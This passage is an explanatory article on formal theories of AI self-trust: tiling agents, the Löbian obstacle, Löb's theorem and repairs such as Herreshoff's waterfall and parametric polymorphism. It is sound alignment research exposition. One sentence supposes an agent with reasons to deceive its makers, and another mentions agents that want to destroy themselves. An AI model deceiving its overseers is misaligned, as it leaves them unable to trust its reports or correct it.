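# Tiling agents, the Löbian obstacle and reflective oracles: formal theories of self-trust and their distance from machine learning

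## What problem were these formalisms meant to solve?

Tiling agents, the Löbian obstacle and reflective oracles come from mathematical work on artificial agents that reason about themselves and one another. Researchers at and around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, produced most of this work between 2012 and 2016. An agent here is any system that receives observations and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. A tiling agent approves the construction of further agents of its own design, so the pattern can repeat without end, like identical tiles across a floor. The Löbian obstacle, named after the logician Martin Löb, limits what an agent can prove about other agents that reason as it does. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that programs can query about one another's behaviour without producing a contradiction.

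The work concerns an agent that can rewrite its own code or write and run another agent. Suppose a program running a power grid finds a faster version of itself. Before it switches over, it needs some reason to believe the new version will run the grid properly in conditions nobody has tried.

Testing gives some reason to expect that a system will behave well in use, but Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, doubted that it could be enough. They cited an experiment that Bird and Layzell described in 2002. A genetic algorithm, which improves designs by variation and selection, was used to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. It turned the tracks of the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. The algorithm could not have found this solution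 on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant. Soares and Fallenstein expected more intelligent systems to find stranger solutions, and concluded that developers would need both tests and a formal account of why the system should behave well in use.

An agent usually can't get such an account by working out what its successor would do in every situation and checking each action, because a successor worth building is usually more capable than its builder. (A successor is an agent that another agent builds, or the same agent after it has changed its own code.) The standard illustration is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. As Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains, if you knew exactly where Deep Blue would move next, you could play as well as it did by copying its moves. (Arbital was a reference website to which several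 people in this field contributed.) Deep Blue's programmers could not play at that level, so they could not foresee its moves. They could still expect it to win, because they knew how it searched through possible moves and replies. *Vingean reflection*, another Arbital entry, describes them as having a justified but abstract belief that the machine was trying to win and reasoning effectively to that end.

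In their 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff used the chess example and gave the name "Vingean principle" to the general observation that an agent that could predict its successor's actions in detail would already be as capable as the successor. The principle is named after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who described the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence as "a place where extrapolation breaks down" in a passage quoted in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*.

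The principle rules out only predicting a successor's actions with less computation than the successor itself uses. A reader of the Arbital page objected that a person with enough paper could work out all of Deep Blue's moves by hand. This is true, but that person would be running Deep Blue, and far too slowly to keep up with the game. The principle also applies only where perfect play is out of reach. In noughts and crosses, a child can learn the best reply to every move, so a supercomputer could not play better.

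Where the principle does hold, an agent has to judge its successor in general terms, which MIRI's researchers called Vingean reflection. The successor's actions appear only inside statements that begin with "for every". For example, the builder of an insulin pump controller may not know which dose it will choose on a given evening, but may be able to show that for every blood-sugar reading, the dose will stay below a safe maximum. Soares and Fallenstein thought existing methods could provide such guarantees for simple machines, such as a military drone that has to obey certain rules of engagement. They considered an artificial general that has to run a whole war a different problem, because so much of its value lies in moves that nobody thought of beforehand.

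The usual model of rational choice, expected utility maximisation, offers little help here. An agent using this model scores each option by how good its possible results are, weighted by how likely they are. To score the option "build this successor", it must work out what the successor would do, which the Vingean principle forbids.

An agent that edits its own code can be described as building a successor. In the model of *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014), an action determines both what the agent does to the world and the agent's next internal state. Changing one line of code, moving to a network of many computers and leaving everything as it was are therefore choices of the same kind, and the agent can evaluate them with the same tools. But this also means that an agent cannot take its own future good behaviour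 for granted. Even an agent that never changes its code has to ask whether it can trust its future self, which will know things it does not know now.

### The vocabulary of proof

To study this kind of reasoning mathematically, the researchers used formal logic to model an agent that accepts general arguments. Their typical agent changes its code only if it finds a proof that the change is safe in some defined sense. Jürgen Schmidhuber had earlier proposed a similar design, the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself when it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement.

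A formal theory is a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference. Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard theory of the whole numbers, includes the axioms that *x* + 0 = *x* and that adding the number after *y* to *x* gives the number after *x* + *y*. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. For example, PA can prove that 1 + 1 = 2. Since 1 is the number after 0, 1 + 1 is the number after 1 + 0 by the second axiom. By the first axiom, 1 + 0 is 1, and the number after 1 is 2. A short program can check every step. Set theories such as ZF and ZFC, in which mathematicians can carry out almost all ordinary mathematics, work the same way. T stands for whichever theory an agent uses.

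A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction. PA with the added axiom 1 + 1 = 3 is inconsistent, because it proves both 2 = 3 and 2 ≠ 3. The ordinary rules of logic allow any sentence to be derived from a contradiction, so an agent with an inconsistent theory could find a "proof" that any change to its code is safe.

Soundness is a stronger requirement than consistency. A theory is sound only if everything it proves is true. A theory whose single axiom is "this bridge will bear ten tonnes" is consistent, because it cannot contradict itself. But if the bridge will bear only eight tonnes, the theory is unsound, and the bridge will collapse under a driver who relies on the theory to cross in a nine-tonne lorry.

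An agent that judges other proof-based agents also has to reason about proofs. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how to give every sentence and proof a code number, so that claims about proofs become claims about numbers. T can then express the claim that T proves a sentence φ. This claim is written □φ, and □ is called the provability predicate. The sentences □(1 + 1 = 2) and 1 + 1 = 2 are both true, but the first is about whether a proof exists. The sentence □(0 = 1) amounts to the claim that T is inconsistent.

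Trust in a theory T can be expressed by the soundness schema, which contains the statement □φ → φ ("if φ is provable in T, then φ is true") for each sentence φ. A parent agent would want the whole schema because, by the Vingean principle, it cannot know in advance which theorems its successor will find and act upon. But when φ is 0 = 1, this statement is equivalent to the consistency of T, and Gödel proved that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem extends this limit to other sentences, so T can prove □φ → φ only when it already proves φ.

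Fallenstein and Soares called it unrealistic to assume that an AI system would reason entirely in proofs, but gave two reasons for making the assumption. First, although logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, it is a natural one for reasoning about source code, so a self-improving system that needed very high confidence in some property of its next version would probably use it. Second, they expected much of the analysis to apply to agents that do not use proofs. Soares and Fallenstein also noted that engineers already often use formal methods where they need extreme reliability, as in autopilot software. MIRI's January 2015 announcement, *New report*, described proof as the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available. That description leaves open how much of what holds for proofs also holds for other kinds of reasoning.

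### Diagonalisation, AIXI and the two questions

The limits on self-knowledge in logic mostly come from one trick, diagonalisation. Suppose that someone offers a perfect predictor, a program P that takes the code of any program which prints 0 or 1 and always reports correctly which digit it will print. Now write a program D that does the following:

1. D obtains a copy of its own code, which a standard programming technique allows.
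2. D runs P on that code.
3. D prints the digit that P did not predict.

D prints 1 if P's answer is 0, and 0 if P's answer is 1. P is wrong about D in both cases, so no such P exists. This argument does not rule out a predictor that sometimes fails to answer, answers at random, or uses computing power that D cannot use.

Fallenstein and Soares traced several famous results to arguments of this form, including Gödel's incompleteness theorems, Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide for every program whether it will ever stop, and Alfred Tarski's proof that a language like that of arithmetic cannot define its own truth. They warned that if a self-modifying agent has too much power to reason about itself, its theory becomes inconsistent and it may approve changes that are obviously bad, but if it has too little, it cannot approve changes that are obviously good.

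The same difficulty shows up in AIXI, the best-known mathematical model of a general intelligent agent, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment, meaning every world whose behaviour some program could generate. It discards the programs that do not fit its observations and weights the rest by length, giving a program of ℓ bits weight 2^−ℓ. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Under some assumptions, AIXI does reasonably well in all computable environments (Demski and Garrabrant, *Embedded Agency*, 2019), but AIXI itself is not computable.

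AIXI therefore cannot appear in any world it considers, because a program for that world would have to produce AIXI's actions, and no program can. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents dualistic, since the agent is made of different and more powerful stuff than its environment. A more careful definition would not solve the problem, because no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. For any prediction program, we can generate a sequence of binary digits by repeatedly running the program on the digits so far and writing down the opposite of its guess. This sequence is computable, yet the program gets every digit wrong. Agents that could run on real hardware have a similar problem. An agent that tries every program up to some time limit needs longer than that limit to run, so it is not among the programs it tries.

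This hardly matters for a lone agent in a simple world, but it does matter when the world contains the agent's future versions or other agents like it. Kumar (2017), in slides on formal methods for AI, noted that a self-improving system has to rely on its successors and that a system among other systems has to rely on its peers. These two cases raise separate questions.

One problem is how an agent could justify trusting a successor with control when the successor reasons better than the agent does. The agent wants a guarantee, but the guarantee doesn't have to specify which particular actions the successor will take.

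The other problem is about prediction among equals. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players may cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Soares and Fallenstein considered an agent that plays against an exact copy of itself. The copy will make the same choice, so the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Standard causal reasoning treats the copy's choice as fixed when comparing the agent's options, which leads the agent to defect. It is not obvious what should replace this reasoning, especially if the opponent runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or matches the agent's choice only 98 per cent of the time.

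Answering one question does not necessarily answer the other, but in both, the reasoner's own reasoning is part of what it reasons about. A parent whose successor relies on theory T has to use T to judge T. A player's complete model of its opponent includes the opponent's model of the player. If one player wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to differ, perfect prediction by both would recreate the programs P and D. Work on the second question led to reflective oracles. In *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) used these oracles to build versions of AIXI that are part of the worlds they model.

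### Where the programme came from, and what its authors claimed

Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, raised the question of self-trust publicly before the tiling paper, in a talk at the 2011 Singularity Summit. The talk was largely about how to build an AI that can prove things about its own proofs and modify itself on that basis, according to *AI reflection problem*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. He and Herreshoff then did the research behind the paper. A MIRI workshop with Mihály Bárász and Paul Christiano substantially refined it in November 2012, and a second workshop refined it further in April 2013. Yudkowsky gave this history in June 2013 in the post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which announced a draft of some 20,000 words for mathematicians. OPFAI stands for "Open Problems in Friendly AI", and friendly AI is his term for AI that reliably benefits people.

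The workshops were part of a strategy that Yudkowsky described in Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). He said that civilisation did not seem to be dealing with the problem on its own, and that MIRI aimed to gather people who could identify the theoretical problems in the way and to find the money to pay them. By the end of 2014, Soares and Fallenstein had set out these problems in a research agenda, which included Vingean reflection and decision theory. A longer report on Vingean reflection followed in January 2015, the fourth of six that MIRI issued to explain the agenda.

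Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that researchers could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, and that people could not safely leave to AI systems. Checking whether an agent deserves trust is a clear example, because an agent with reasons to deceive its makers can't be relied on to do the checking.

In a footnote to the tiling paper, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff say that they are not predicting that the difficulty will block the development of AI, and that they are not offering a design for a real system. Soares and Fallenstein's agenda made a larger claim for theory in general and supported it with the history of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because the position on the board does not determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves and backtracks from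 the results. No machine could complete that search, but the idea gave programmers the concepts they needed to write and judge practical shortcuts. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to develop similar concepts for general intelligence.

The comparison fairly describes what Soares and Fallenstein hoped for, but it is weak evidence that they would achieve it. In hindsight, trees and backtracking were clearly the right concepts for chess. In 2014 nobody could know whether proofs and provability would be the right ones for self-improving machines, and Soares and Fallenstein presented formal logic only as a good place to start. They conceded that application has often come before theory, but argued that in safety-critical work, where mistakes can kill people, certain theoretical insights have to come first.

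## Why can an agent not prove that a successor like itself is safe?

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 MIRI report, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, starts with a parent agent, A1, deciding whether to build a child, A0. Both agents reason in the same theory T and pursue the same goal G. The child takes an action only when it has found a proof in T that the action will achieve G. A1 can read the child's code, so it knows that the child obeys this rule. But A1 obeys the same rule, so it may build A0 only if it can prove that A0's actions will achieve G. Knowing the child's rule does not help A1 find that proof. According to the report's abstract, this difficulty arises when one constructs the formalism "in the most straightforward way".

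### The missing step

Let Do(a) stand for the sentence "A0 takes action a". From the child's code, A1 can prove this for every action a:

Do(a) → □(Do(a) → G)

In words, if A0 takes an action, then T proves that the action leads to G. A1 wants to prove something shorter for every action a:

Do(a) → G

To get there, A1 has to remove the □, and for that it needs one more statement about every action:

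□(Do(a) → G) → (Do(a) → G)

This is the soundness schema, applied to the child's actions. People take this step without noticing it, as when an engineer hears that a colleague has correctly proved a bridge safe and concludes that the bridge is safe. But by Löb's theorem, T can prove the statement for every action only if T can already prove Do(a) → G for every action in some other way, so A1 cannot rely on this argument to reach its conclusion.

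### Löb's theorem and its proof

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked what can be concluded about a sentence that asserts its own provability. Löb answered three years later, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts, with a more general result: if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. Henkin's sentence is equivalent to its own provability, so T proves □φ → φ for that sentence and therefore proves the sentence itself.

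Löb's proof resembles an old puzzle about the sentence "If this sentence is true, then pigs can fly". If the sentence is true, then what it says holds, so pigs can fly. We have now shown that if the sentence is true, then pigs can fly. The sentence says the same thing, so it is true, and pigs can fly. Löb's proof replaces truth with provability in T. For any φ, Gödel's method of coding sentences as numbers gives a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → φ ("if L is provable, then φ").

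The proof also needs three properties of provability:

- If T proves A, then T proves □A, because T can carry out the mechanical check of a proof.
- T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). A proof of A → B and a proof of A join into a proof of B.
- T proves □A → □□A, because T can prove that a correct proof always passes the check.

Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Then T proves each of these lines in turn:

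1. □L → □(□L → φ). L is equivalent to □L → φ, so a proof of L extends to a proof of □L → φ.
2. □L → (□□L → □φ). Someone with a proof of □L → φ needs only a proof of □L to get a proof of φ.
3. □L → □□L. If L has a proof, then T can check it and so prove □L.
4. □L → □φ. Line 3 supplies what line 2 asks for, so if L is provable, φ is provable too.
5. □L → φ. This follows from line 4 and the assumption □φ → φ.
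6. L. Line 5 is exactly what L means, so T has proved L.
7. □L. T has a proof of L, so it can prove that L is provable.
8. φ. This follows from lines 5 and 7.

Only line 5 uses the assumption. Without it, the derivation in T would stop at line 4, which shows that a proof of L would yield a proof of φ but does not provide a proof of L.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when φ is 0 = 1. Then □φ → φ amounts to the consistency of T, so if T proves it, T also proves 0 = 1. Any theory of this kind that proves its own consistency is therefore inconsistent.

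The argument works even when □ is not about arithmetic, as long as □ has the same three properties and the language contains a sentence like L. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) applies it to the standard logics of knowledge and belief. Suppose □φ means "the agent knows φ". In the most common logic of knowledge, the agent knows every theorem, knows whatever follows from what it knows, and knows that it knows it. Another axiom says that whatever the agent knows is true, which is the soundness schema for knowledge. If we add L, Löb's theorem implies that the agent knows every sentence, including 0 = 1. The standard logic of belief has a weaker axiom, that the agent never believes a contradiction, but it also fails when L is added.

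Defenders of these logics can reply that their languages have no sentence like L. Ahrenbach thinks this makes the logics unfit to describe people, who understand such sentences, and points out that game theorists already use a self-referential notion, common knowledge. (A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.) The comparison is weak because L mentions its own provability in an "if" clause. The definition of common knowledge has no such clause, which is why logicians can add common knowledge to these logics without contradiction. Ahrenbach's argument does show that an agent would not escape the obstacle just by reasoning about what it knows instead of what it can prove. Because of the same clash, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls it misguided to combine knowledge and formal provability in one system.

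### Accepting every proof, but not provability

A1 accepts every proof that anyone shows it. For any particular list of lines p, T can even prove "if p is a proof of φ, then φ". If p is a correct proof of φ, T can prove φ by the same steps. If p contains a mistake, T can prove that p is not a proof. But T cannot prove the implication for all possible lists at once, without examining each one, and □φ → φ requires this.

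In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver describes a machine that is permitted to perform some action once it has verified a sentence A. To save time, it builds an assistant that looks for proofs in the same theory, T. The assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine knows that the assistant reasons correctly within T, but it can conclude only that A is provable, which does not permit it to act. It must check the proof line by line, although it knows how the check will turn out. The same problem can arise without an assistant, because the machine may find a short proof that A is provable when the proof of A itself is too long for any computer to write out.

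The machine's designers can easily handle these two cases by letting it act on a proof of □A as well as on a proof of A. But the machine might prove only that either A or □A holds, without proving either one. It then cannot act, even though A ought to be true either way.

General statements cause worse trouble. Let A(n) mean "the list with code number n is not a proof of 0 = 1". T can prove that it proves A(n) for every n, by considering two possibilities:

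- If the list is not a proof of 0 = 1, a mechanical check will establish this.
- If the list is a proof of 0 = 1, then T is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n).

So a machine that uses T can prove that every case A(n) is provable. But T cannot prove the general statement "for every n, A(n)", because that statement expresses the consistency of T. The parent agent has this problem because its conclusions about its child are general statements of this kind.

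Weaver also considered a cruder remedy, in which the machine ignores the □ wherever it occurs. This fails because removing a □ can make a true sentence false. For example, PA proves that if PA proves its own consistency, then 0 = 1 is provable in PA. Without the □s, the sentence becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

### The two registers

A small example shows the effect of the missing step. Agent A1 has to set two registers (memory cells that each hold a number) so that the numbers add up to 8 and multiply to 12. It scores 20 for a correct pair, 0 for leaving the registers alone and −1000 for a wrong pair. The answer is 2 and 6. A1 could write these numbers itself, but it is considering a child that will search for the answer, as it would have to do if the problem were harder. The child writes a pair only when it has proved in T that the pair is correct.

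A1 has no difficulty with the correct pair. It needs the statement "if T proves that 2 and 6 are correct, then they are correct", and T can prove this by multiplying them. The difficulty is with pairs that the child should never write, such as 3 and 5. For this pair A1 needs "if T proves that 3 × 5 = 12, then 3 × 5 = 12". Since 3 × 5 is 15, the statement is true only if T does not prove that 3 × 5 = 12. An inconsistent theory would prove it, along with everything else, so to rule out the child's writing 3 and 5, A1 would have to prove that T is consistent.

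So A1 cannot rule out that building the child would score −1000, but it can prove that leaving the registers alone scores 0. It therefore leaves them alone and forgoes 20 points, although any mathematician who trusts T can see that the child would have earned them.

In a problem this small, A1 can instead run the child's program step by step, see that it writes 2 and 6, and prove the result correct. A1 can always prove in T what a program does once that program has finished. But A1 has then done all of the child's work and no longer needs a child. In a larger problem, where the successor must respond to events nobody has foreseen, A1 cannot do this and has to use the general argument.

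### The suggester-verifier agent

A1 and A0 either reach a goal or fail to reach it. Fallenstein and Soares found the same gap in a design that compares expected utilities, the suggester-verifier agent. It has three parts. A fallback policy f gives a safe default action f(o) for each observation o. A suggester, which may be very clever and which nobody fully trusts, proposes a different action a and supplies a proof in T. A verifier checks the proof. The agent takes the proposed action only if the proof is valid and establishes that

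EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o))

where EU(o, a) is the expected utility of taking action a after observing o. Otherwise, the agent takes the default action.

In the power grid of the earlier example, the default might be to keep the current settings. If the suggester proposes a new route for the electricity, the verifier requires a proof that the new route will be at least as good in expectation as the default. The agent needs a precise definition of expected utility that proofs can refer to, but it never has to calculate the expected utility as a number.

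A designer can defend this agent with a short argument. The agent takes either the default action or one that T proves to be at least as good, so as long as T's theorems are true, it does at least as well as its fallback policy. This holds however unreliable the suggester is, since a bad suggestion will have no valid proof.

Now suppose the suggester proposes that the agent replace itself with a new version that has a better suggester. The new version will make an observation o′ and respond with an action π′(o′), so the expected utility of the replacement is

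EU(o, a) = P(∗) · u∗ + Σ P(o′) · EU′(o′, π′(o′))

Here P(o′) is the probability of each possible observation, and EU′ is the expected utility of the new version's response. The term with ∗ covers cases where the boundary between the agent and the world breaks down, for example because someone removes the computer's memory while the program is running. The utility is then u∗.

Fallenstein and Soares assumed that T can prove this equation. They also assumed that T can prove that the new fallback policy, if the new version always followed it, would do at least as well as the old one. What remains is to show that for every observation, the new version's choice is at least as good as its own fallback action:

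EU′(o′, π′(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, f′(o′))

The old version tries to repeat the designer's argument. By reading the new code, it can prove that the new version will either take its fallback action or have a proof that its choice is at least as good. To conclude that the choice is at least as good, the old version needs the soundness schema for the new version's theory. If that theory is also T, the old version cannot take this step.

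By Löb's theorem, T could prove the required part of the schema only if it could already prove that every possible action, after every possible observation, was at least as good as the fallback action. That would mean the fallback policy was the worst possible policy. In the power grid, keeping the current settings would be no better than cutting off every hospital. A sound T cannot prove this if the fallback policy is at all sensible.

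Unlike the agent, its designers trust T without having to prove in T that it is sound, but they cannot simply write this trust into the agent. Fallenstein and Soares noted that one can construct a theory that extends ZFC and has the soundness schema for itself among its axioms. But that theory proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent, and an agent that used it could prove any replacement safe.

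### Continue, quit or explode

In these examples, an agent misses an opportunity because it cannot exclude a disaster that will not happen. *a simple model of the loebstacle*, a post whose title uses a nickname for the Löbian obstacle, reduces this to a game with an endless line of agents, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each agent can do one of three things:

- If it quits, it gets 0.
- If it explodes, it gets −10.
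- If agent n continues, it gets 2^−n plus whatever agent n + 1 gets.

If every agent continues, agent 0 gets 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. If agent 0 continues and agent 1 explodes, agent 0 gets 1 − 10 = −9.

Each agent has a list of claims of the form "this action will get me at least *u*". It goes down the list and takes the first action whose claim it can prove in PA. Suppose agent 1's list starts with the claim that exploding will get it at least −5. This claim is false, so PA does not prove it if PA is consistent, and agent 1 does not explode.

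Agent 0 cannot prove this. PA would prove every claim if it were inconsistent, and agent 1 would then explode at once. So to prove that continuing will get it more than −9, agent 0 would have to prove that PA is consistent. It can easily prove that quitting will get it 0. If its list includes that claim, it quits, even though agent 1 would not have exploded.

Changing the order of search can remove the problem. Suppose PA can prove that the first claim on every agent's list is that continuing will get it at least some amount just below the full payoff from an unbroken line. If PA proved that all the agents continue, it would also prove each agent's first claim, so they would all continue. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if it is provable that all the agents continue, then they all continue". By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that all the agents continue, so they all do.

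This success depends on the order in which agents consider their options. An agent may safely consider certain claims about quitting first, because if its theory were inconsistent and it quit by mistake, the agent before it would still keep its own 2^−n. But self-trust fails if any agent has to consider exploding before it reaches a correct claim about continuing. The post concluded that this was not a robust foundation for Vingean reflection. A designer would have to control the order for every later agent, and a successor with a better search method would probably use a different one.

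### A chain of weaker theories

Löb's theorem stops T from proving its own soundness schema, but a stronger theory can prove it. Let T0 be ZFC, and let T1 be T0 with the soundness schema for T0 as additional axioms. T2 adds the schema for T1, and so on. Each theory in the sequence can prove the soundness schema for every earlier one. Fallenstein and Soares noted that all of these theories are consistent if there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a very large infinite set whose existence mathematicians usually assume to show that ZFC is consistent.

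An agent that uses T7 can therefore approve a successor that uses T6, which can approve one that uses T5. After seven rewrites, the agent uses T0 and cannot approve any further rewrite in this way. Since leaving the code alone also counts as choosing a successor, an agent that uses T7 cannot use this argument to justify keeping T7 even for one more step.

Starting with a stronger theory allows more rewrites, but still only finitely many. Mathematicians extend the whole numbers with infinite ordinals, the smallest of which, ω, comes after 0, 1, 2 and all the rest. An agent that uses Tω, a theory containing every Tn, can trust a successor that uses any Tn. But that successor has to use a particular Tn, perhaps T1,000,000, which leaves at most a million further rewrites. An agent could start at a much larger ordinal and have more freedom in choosing each step down, but its line of successors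 would still end, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

The successors also lose mathematical ability. A standard example comes from the sequences that Reuben Goodstein described in 1944. Each sequence starts with a whole number, written as a sum of powers of 2 with the exponents also written in powers of 2. Changing every 2 to a 3 and subtracting 1 gives the next number. This number is written in powers of 3 in the same way, and changing every 3 to a 4 and subtracting 1 gives the number after it. The base keeps rising by one at each step until the sequence reaches 0.

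From 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. From 4, it begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83 and keeps growing. It eventually reaches 0, but the number of steps has more than 120 million digits. Goodstein proved that every such sequence reaches 0. In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA cannot prove this.

For each particular starting number, PA proves that the sequence reaches 0. PA also proves that such a proof exists for every starting number. A theory that adds the soundness schema for PA can go from "for every number, PA proves that the sequence reaches 0" to "for every number, the sequence reaches 0". PA cannot take this step, for the same reason that A1 cannot approve A0.

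Suppose a parent uses this stronger theory and its child uses PA. Someone offers them a controller that runs a Goodstein sequence from any number the user enters and opens a valve when the sequence reaches 0. The parent can prove that the valve will always open eventually, but the child cannot, so the child would reject a design that its parent could approve. The same kind of loss occurs at every step down the chain, because each theory proves the consistency of the one below it, which the lower theory cannot prove itself if it is consistent.

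## Can an agent approve an endless line of successors?

The countdown of theories lets an agent that starts with T7 approve seven rewrites and no more. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted a solution to do better. Their 2013 paper asked for four things:

- Endless trust: each agent in the line can approve the next, without end, and no agent is much weaker at mathematics than the first.
- Coherent general belief: an agent that can prove that every case of a general statement is provable can also prove the general statement.
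- Self-trust: an agent that inspects its own code, unchanged, can approve of it.
- Equal treatment of proofs: a proof that another machine has found counts for as much as one that the agent has found itself.

Weaver concluded that no consistent theory can have coherent general belief in this form if it includes PA and a program can list its axioms. T can prove that every case of its own consistency statement is provable, so coherent general belief would let T prove its own consistency. A designer could settle for letting the agent act as though it had proved the general statement.

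Without self-trust, an agent may harm itself. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a post written after a MIRI summer workshop, describes agents with a strict safety rule that want to destroy themselves because they cannot prove they will be safe later. A lack of self-trust also hampers Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which has to prove that a rewrite is better than staying as it is. Fallenstein and Soares pointed out that the machine cannot prove its own theory is consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the unchanged machine could find a "proof" in favour of any policy, and it might happen to adopt the best one. So the machine cannot prove that any rewrite would do strictly better.

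Equal treatment of proofs matters even to an agent on its own. Suppose an agent runs out of memory and stores its theorems in a notebook. Later it needs to know whether φ is true and finds φ written there. Like the machine that gets a report from its assistant, it can conclude only □φ and has to prove φ again.

### Theories that trust the next in line

We say that one theory trusts another if it includes the soundness schema for the other. In the countdown, each theory trusts the one below it. The obvious way to make the line endless is to count upwards instead. Let U0 be PA with the soundness schema for U1, let U1 be PA with the schema for U2, and so on. An agent that uses U0 could then approve a successor that uses U1, and the numbers would never run out.

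This definition looks circular, because each theory depends on the next and no theory comes last. But exactly one sequence of theories fits it, according to a result by Will Sawin and Fallenstein that Stiennon, in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, wrote up after a MIRI workshop in December 2013. The real trouble is that the theories are inconsistent:

1. Suppose U0 contains a proof of 0 = 1. Raise every index in the proof by one, so that U1 becomes U2, U2 becomes U3 and so on. All the theories follow the same pattern, so the result is a proof of 0 = 1 in U1.
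2. PA can verify this translation. U0 therefore proves that if U0 is inconsistent, so is U1.
3. U0 trusts U1, so it proves that U1 is consistent.
4. From lines 2 and 3, U0 proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, U0 is inconsistent.

The theories are so alike that trusting the next one amounts to trusting oneself under another name.

### Herreshoff's waterfall

Herreshoff's repair, which his colleagues called the waterfall, uses a different theory Wn for each number n. Wn consists of PA and the principle that if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then whatever W(n+1) proves is true.

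The condition is easy to meet for an agent at any particular level. An agent that uses W5 decodes the number 5, sees that it is not a proof of a contradiction in ZF, and then has the full soundness schema for W6. It can therefore approve a successor that uses W6. That successor can check 6 in the same way and approve one that uses W7. If ZF is consistent, no check fails. The translation that ruined the first sequence no longer works, because raising the indices turns a claim about the number 5 into a claim about the number 6.

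The argument that W0 is consistent has an odd shape. Start inside ZF and suppose that ZF is inconsistent. Then some smallest number n encodes a contradiction in ZF, and the condition fails at level n. Wn therefore adds nothing to PA. W(n−1) adds the soundness schema for PA, W(n−2) adds the schema for W(n−1), and so on down to W0. This is a finite countdown like the one in the previous section, and ZF can prove that every theory in it is consistent. So ZF proves this statement:

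If ZF is inconsistent, then W0 is consistent.

The contrapositive is "if W0 is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent". Reasoning outside ZF, we can suppose that W0 is inconsistent. ZF then proves that W0 is inconsistent, and therefore that ZF is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZF must then be inconsistent. So W0 is consistent if ZF is.

But W0 also proves a false statement, that ZF is inconsistent. If we add to W0 the assumption that ZF is consistent, every condition in the sequence holds. Each theory then trusts the next unconditionally, and the contradiction in the first sequence returns. Because the added assumption leads to a contradiction, W0 proves that the assumption is false.

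An agent that uses the waterfall has a proof that some number encodes a contradiction in ZF, but it can check 0, 1, 2 and so on without ever finding one that does. This is not a formal contradiction, because the theory does not prove which number it is. Such a theory has only nonstandard models, meaning that its axioms hold only in number systems that contain extra "numbers" beyond all the ordinary ones. In these systems, the number that encodes the contradiction is one of the extra ones, which no agent will ever reach.

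### An unknown number of steps

Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism uses a single theory for every agent in the line. Its language has an extra symbol, κ, for a whole number that nobody specifies. The theory, K, consists of PA and a weakened form of self-trust:

If κ > 0 and K proves φ(κ), then φ(κ−1) is true.

Consider an insulin pump controller that can replace itself with a new version after each dose. It may act only if K proves that the next κ doses will all stay below the safe maximum. It is now considering a safe dose, followed by a handover to a child that obeys the same rule. It can reason in K as follows:

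- If κ is 0, there are no doses to check.
- If κ is greater than 0, the child acts only on a proof in K that its next κ doses are safe. By the new axiom, the child's next κ−1 doses really are safe. The parent can check its own dose directly, which makes κ safe doses in all.

The parent approves the child, although both use K, and the child can approve its own successor in the same way.

K avoids the Löbian obstacle because its axiom lets it trust what it proves about κ only for κ − 1. For the sentence 0 = 1, which does not mention κ, the axiom yields only "if κ > 0, then K is consistent". To prove its own consistency, K would need to prove κ > 0, which it cannot do because its axioms also hold when κ is 0.

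We can prove by induction that K is true for every value of κ. When κ is 0, the new axiom holds trivially because its condition is false. Now suppose that all the theorems of K are true when κ is some number n. When κ is n + 1, the axiom becomes "if K proves φ(κ), then φ(n) is true", which follows from what we supposed. So the axioms are also true when κ is n + 1. A designer who follows this argument knows that the controller will be safe for any number of doses, but the controller itself can prove safety only for κ doses.

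The method works only for goals that an agent can divide into steps and certify up to a horizon, so the agent trusts its successors about some of its possible goals but not all.

### A sequence of true theories

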